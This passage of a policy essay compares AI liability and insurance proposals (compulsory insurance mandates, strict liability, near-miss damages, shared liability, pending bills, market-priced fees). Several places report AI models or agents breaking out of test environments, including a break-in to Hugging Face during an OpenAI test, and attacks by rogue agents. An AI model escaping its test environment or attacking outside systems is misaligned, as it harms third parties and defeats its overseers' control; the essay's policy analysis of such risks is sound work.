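A judgment-proof company has no reason to buy insurance against losses it could never pay, so Trout thinks governments would have to require it. Two versions of such a requirement, which lawyers call a mandate, would have very different results:

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
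| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, mostly small | Named catastrophes |
| May insurers exclude catastrophes? | Yes | No |
| May developers use their own captives? | Yes | No |
| Likely insurer | Several competing companies | One mutual or industry pool |

Under the broad mandate, Trout expects insurers to compete on price and wait for losses before they study the risk. They would exclude the worst disasters wherever the law allowed. The largest developers would insure with captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. Google's parent company and Microsoft already have them. A captive's staff would have little power to threaten their owner with cancellation over a problem such as a badly sealed test environment.

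Trout doesn't expect private insurers to offer much more than $500 million of cover, and the narrow mandate requires more than that. This is partly deliberate, because developers would then have to form a mutual. If they didn't, the government would make insurers set up a pool. Either body would have billions of dollars at risk on a handful of customers and no other business, so it could study each customer closely. Trout would also require a strong financial rating, so that developers couldn't satisfy the law with a cheap policy from an insurer that would collapse after a disaster.

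Trout works for AIUC, which would gain from more demand for AI insurance. However, AIUC did not fund this research, and Trout finished it before joining. The narrow mandate would also be an unlikely way to promote AIUC, since it would send the biggest developers elsewhere.

Even with a $2 billion policy, the precaution would save the $10 billion developer less than it costs. At the 6% to 10% of the limit that insurers indicated to Trout, the developer would pay a premium of $120 million to $200 million a year. If halving the risk also halved the premium, the precaution would save $60 million to $100 million on the policy. With the $50 million the developer already saved by lowering its own chance of ruin, the total would be $110 million to $150 million, while the precaution costs $200 million. If insurers added no margin for their ignorance of the risk, the premium would be just $20 million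 a year, and halving the risk would save only $10 million of it.

For smaller disasters, the same policy could do harm by weakening developers' incentive to prevent them. A $10 billion company without insurance would pay for a $1 billion break-in itself, whereas an insurer would cover the whole loss apart from any deductible. Whether the mandate works therefore depends heavily on what the insurer does besides charging a premium. It could require developers to keep test environments off the internet, inspect them, and refuse to renew the policy of any developer that failed the inspection.

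### Inspections at nuclear plants

American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the first layer of cover for American reactors, is the best example of an insurer doing this. Its nuclear engineers regularly inspect the plants it covers and share their findings and recommendations with the operators. They also give each plant an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the premium. Operators must carry the insurance and can't easily buy it elsewhere, so the pool doesn't have to be lenient to keep their business.

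The ratings seem to reflect how safe plants are, since they correlate with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports and with an industry safety index that is normally private. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives insurers a good share of the credit for a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents at American plants.

It is hard to establish how much of the improvement was due to the insurers. The plants also had a strict federal regulator and an industry body that could embarrass a careless operator in front of its board. An insurer that read the regulator's reports would produce ratings that agreed with them, even if it discovered nothing new. The correlation shows only that the insurers could tell safer plants from less safe ones.

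AI models change too fast for an inspection to stay valid for long, but some of what went wrong in 2026 involved the basic infrastructure and procedures around them. A competent engineer could check in an afternoon whether a test environment can reach the internet, who receives an alert and how quickly anyone reads it, and could repeat the check unannounced.

### The case from cyber insurance

Many people once expected cyber insurers to play this role. *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) begins with a meeting that the US Department of Homeland Security held in October 2012 on how to grow the cyber insurance market. In theory, insurers would learn from their claims which defences worked and give discounts for them, as they do for sprinklers in a building. They could also update their requirements every year, while a government might take many years to pass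 one rule.

The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that it did little for security because insurers couldn't tell good security from bad. Their questionnaires asked whether a company encrypted its data or used multifactor authentication, but a company could truthfully answer yes even if its encryption was poor or some old accounts lacked multifactor authentication. Most insurers didn't check the answers in depth, and set premiums mainly by revenue and industry. A company that spent a million dollars on better security and saw no change in its premium would reasonably conclude that its insurer didn't care about the improvement.

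Insurers also weren't sure which security measures to require, but they could see how much lawsuits cost. A 2015 Ponemon Institute study put the average legal bill for a data breach at $1.07 million, compared with $990,000 for detection and investigation and $170,000 for notifying people. An insurer could therefore save a lot of money by making its customers harder to sue. Schwarcz and Wolff describe insurers bringing in lawyers early to keep investigators' findings out of court. Trout concedes that these lawyers have sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked. This strengthens the company's legal defence but leaves it knowing less about how to prevent another attack.

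Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be worse in nearly every respect, including how little experts agree about what makes a system safe. In an Accenture survey, only 20% of companies were confident they could secure their generative AI models against cyber risks. In an IBM study, 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those had no access controls on their AI systems. Developers might respond to greater liability with symbolic safeguards that look good in court.

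Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests now, instead of waiting for insurers. California passed its law on notifying victims of data breaches in 2002, and Congress took another 20 years to require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff admit that regulators, like insurers, don't know which AI safeguards work best. But a regulator can at least make companies hand over the data, which would also benefit insurers.

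The pricing evidence is the strongest part of this case. Gallagher Re's scans could identify the riskiest customers, yet insurers had not been charging them enough. This underpricing came partly from ignorance and partly from competition, and only the ignorance would affect a pool or mutual with no competitors. The critique therefore weakens the case for the broad mandate much more than the case for the narrow one.

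### What insurers' requirements achieved

Some of the insurers' demands did change what companies do. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, a Tech Policy Press article, credits insurers with helping to make multifactor authentication standard. Trout adds that insurers now agree on requiring it, along with software that monitors individual computers for signs of an intruder. Insurers also now scan customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud providers.

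Widespread adoption is not the same as fewer break-ins, and in Marsh McLennan's data multifactor authentication made less difference than insurers had expected.

Trout's best example of insurers reducing harm comes from factories. In the 1910s American states made employers liable for injuries at work, whether or not the employer was careless. Employers' insurers then had little to gain from arguing about fault and a lot to gain from preventing injuries, for example by getting guards put on saws. They sent safety engineers into the factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machines and working conditions also changed for other reasons in those years, so insurers weren't responsible for the whole decline.

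### Crude prices and the amount of activity

Trout's main reply to Schwarcz and Wolff is that even a crude premium can limit how much a company does, even if it doesn't make the company more careful. Suppose an insurer can't tell safe agents from unsafe ones and charges every developer 2 cents for each task its agents carry out. Developers will drop uses that earn them 1 cent a task and keep those that earn 10 cents, so agents will carry out fewer tasks that could lead to a disaster. But the premium gives developers no reason to make their agents safer, because they would still pay 2 cents a task if their agents were twice as safe.

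This is a fair point, and cyber insurers have kept total losses under control with prices nearly as crude. The point matters most if developers are deploying AI too fast because they are racing each other, as Trout believes. A premium would make developers pay some of the cost of a future disaster when they make the decision, at which point an overconfident founder might otherwise ignore it.

However, the premium has to be based on the activity that creates the risk. Models broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI test, before anyone had paid to use them for that purpose. A premium based on revenue or customer tasks would have been the same whether OpenAI ran ten such tests or ten thousand. To cover this kind of incident, the insurer would have to base the premium on computing power or on the number of test runs in which a model could attack real systems, and the developer would have to report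 those numbers honestly.

### Proposals to change the law on liability

Weil would treat developing frontier AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which the law considers abnormally dangerous. Anyone who carries out such an activity is strictly liable, meaning they must pay for the harm it causes even if they were careful. Victims would no longer have to prove negligence, but the $10 billion company would still be unable to pay the full damages from a catastrophe.

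Weil's answer is to make developers pay for near misses. If an AI system does some limited harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen. In the example, the expected damage is $1 billion a year. The damages that would make the developer face all of it depend on how many near misses there are for each catastrophe:

| Near misses per catastrophe | Near misses a year | Punitive damages needed for each | Could the $10 billion company pay? |
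|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | $100 million | Yes |
| 10 | 0.1 | $10 billion | Only by giving up everything |
| 2 | 0.02 | $50 billion | No |

The scheme therefore works only if a dangerous model usually causes minor incidents before a catastrophic one, as Weil says. Trout objects that courts have never used punitive damages like this, that doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process, and that juries would be guessing at the odds. If a jury thought the Hugging Face breach had one chance in 1,000 of becoming a $100 billion disaster, the damages would be $100 million. At one chance in 100,000 they would be $1 million, and it is hard to see what evidence would settle which estimate was right. The scheme would also make it expensive for developers to admit to near misses, and most of what outsiders know about the incidents of 2026 comes from developers' voluntary disclosures.

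In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes making other AI developers pay any damages that the responsible developer can't. If the $10 billion company caused the disaster and four competitors split the remaining $90 billion equally, each would owe $22.5 billion. Each competitor would face an expected loss of $225 million a year from a company it doesn't control, which would give it a strong reason to ask how that company runs its tests. Friedman hopes the developers would share safety tools, agree on audits and set up a mutual insurer, with an exemption from competition law if necessary.

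The shares would not be equal in practice. Friedman suggests a formula based on measures such as computing power, the size of a developer's models and its revenue from AI. These are easy to measure, but they reward a developer for being small rather than careful, the same fault that Schwarcz and Wolff find in cyber premiums. To keep the company at fault from relying on its competitors, Friedman would normally make it spend all its own money first. A $22.5 billion bill could bankrupt some of the competitors.

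For events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have, Trout prefers strict liability that falls on the developer alone, up to a cap, with compulsory insurance. Under a negligence rule, an insurer can save money by keeping industry standards low, because courts judge carelessness by what other companies do. Under strict liability, the insurer saves money mainly by preventing accidents. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful. Weil rejects the cap on nuclear liability as a model for AI, arguing that such a cap makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims rather than prevent the disaster.

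The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written a bill for American states to copy. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for harm that kills 100 people, seriously injures 500 or does more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months, or that significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. It would apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. They could not defend themselves by arguing that the model acted on its own, or use contracts to make their customers pay instead. A developer that released a model for anyone to download would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

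The bill suits cases where an agent breaks out of a test, because nobody has to prove who was careless. It is less clear whether the bill would cover the loss in the example contract, because a court might not count losses such as lost trade as damage to property. The bill doesn't require insurance, so a developer worth $10 billion would still have only $10 billion to lose. Other developers would share liability only if they had helped to create the model, for example by training an earlier version.

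If the $10 billion company did $100 billion of damage, the proposals would divide the loss like this, assuming that courts found it liable and that Trout's insurance covered $2 billion:

| Rule | The company | Insurers | Other developers | Victims or taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if victims can prove it | $10 billion | Whatever cover it chose to buy | Nothing | About $90 billion |
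| Future of Life Institute's bill | $10 billion | Whatever cover it chose to buy | Only those that helped create the model | Up to $90 billion |
| Trout | $10 billion | $2 billion | Nothing, unless they form a mutual | $88 billion |
| Friedman | $10 billion | Whatever cover it chose to buy | Up to $90 billion | Nothing, if the others can pay |
| Weil | $10 billion, plus damages for earlier near misses | Whatever cover it chose to buy | Nothing | About $90 billion |

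The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld objects to strict liability because of its cost. In an abstract posted by Robinette, Geistfeld points out that many victims already have their own insurance, such as health insurance. If AI companies must also insure the same injuries, the public pays for coverage twice, the second time through higher prices. For example, if strict liability prevented $20 million of injuries a year but added $50 million to the cost of insurance, the people it was meant to protect would be $30 million worse off.

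This is a good argument against strict liability for every mistake a chatbot makes. It is weaker for catastrophic break-ins, because so few cyber losses are insured that there is little existing coverage to duplicate.

### Where the bills stand

Congress is considering several proposals, which are at early stages. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers and deployers under federal product liability law (Leake Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The draft's effect on liability would depend on whether the override also removed victims'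 rights under state law.

The summer's breaches then gave the subject some urgency. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that senators from both parties wanted civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, partly to stop attacks by rogue agents. On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The bill was still a draft at that point (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

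State legislatures have considered both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. California's governor vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have made some developers liable for harm their models caused. The law that replaced it, SB 53, mainly requires disclosure and caps penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that does more than $1 billion of damage. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would exempt developers that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for critical harms, unless they caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI backed the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. On 22 May 2026, the state senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills, which usually means a bill has stalled.

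A shield like that would remove most of the reason to insure. A developer that was merely careless would owe nothing for a $1 billion break-in, so the fair premium for that risk would be close to zero however dangerous its agents were. The low premium would not be evidence that a break-in was unlikely.

The European Union has dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove their case. It has instead revised its older directive on defective products (Tran 2026, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*). The revised rules treat software as a product and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They compensate only individuals, so a company would need another legal basis to claim for servers wrecked by an AI agent.

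### Tying a rule to a market price

A government could act on a market price without waiting for a lawsuit, by charging developers a fee that rises with the price of the example contract or by requiring more insurance when the price is high. Trout suggests that prediction markets might one day help a government set premiums for the disaster coverage it guarantees, but thinks they need considerable work first. Weil and Arnold consider a tax on AI risk impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance.

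A thin market would make such a fee absurdly easy to cheat. Suppose a developer's fee is the contract's price times $1 billion, so that at 2 cents it owes $20 million. The contract trades on a sponsored market maker with b at $100,000, and the true chance of an incident is 2%. By betting against an incident, the developer can push the price down to 1 cent:

- Cost of the bets: $100,000 × ln(0.02/0.01) = about $69,300
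- Payout if there is no incident: about $70,300
- Average loss on the bets: about $390
- Reduction in the fee: $10 million

Honest traders would then have a reason to buy, and the price would recover. But the developer could push it down again hundreds of times and still save far more on the fee than it lost trading. Making the market 100 times as large would raise the average loss to only about $39,000 per attempt. Basing the fee on the average price over a year would help more, since the developer would have to hold the price down all year while everyone else traded against it.

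The fee would also have to depend on each developer's own risk, or no developer would gain much by becoming safer. That would require a separate contract for each company, which would give competitors a reason to push up the price of a rival's contract. Raising it from 2 cents to 4 would add $20 million to the rival's fee. It would cost the bettor about $2,060, most of which they would get back on average.

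A regulator could forbid developers to trade, but would then have to monitor trading by their staff, investors and friendly funds. Developers could also lower the price without trading. They could disclose incidents more slowly, so that fewer came to light before the contract's deadline, or lobby for a narrower definition of an AI agent.

Tying a drastic measure to the price creates a different problem, even if nobody cheats. Suppose the government will halt a developer's training whenever its contract reaches 5 cents, and the chance of an incident is 8% without a halt and 1% with one. At any price of 5 cents or more, the halt would make the contract worth only 1 cent, while at any lower price training would continue and the contract would be worth 8 cents. No price would be correct, and traders would be betting as much on whether the government would order the halt as on the model's risk.

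Prices that a developer pays are harder to fake. AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could require developers to carry a minimum amount of catastrophe bond cover as a condition of their licence. Suppose investors want 12% a year to hold $400 million of these bonds, and the developer finds a friendly fund that will accept 8%. The developer saves $16 million a year, but the fund gives up the same amount, so together they gain nothing. The fund is in effect a captive insurer, and the regulator could bar it for the same reason.

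That protection disappears if the government uses the bond's rate to set some other charge. If the government charged the developer the same rate for a $10 billion guarantee, the cut from 12% to 8% would save the developer $400 million, and the developer could easily repay the fund's $16 million in secret. A regulator should therefore require developers to buy cover from independent investors or insurers at whatever price they charge, and should not use that price to set a larger charge.

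An event contract could still have a modest official use in prompting inspections. If the price of a developer's contract doubled, the regulator or the developer's insurer could inspect the developer's test environments within a week. A false alarm would waste some engineers' time. The developer would gain much less by holding the price down than it would if it paid a fee based on that price. It might still try, because this costs little in a thin market, so inspectors should also make random visits when the price is low.
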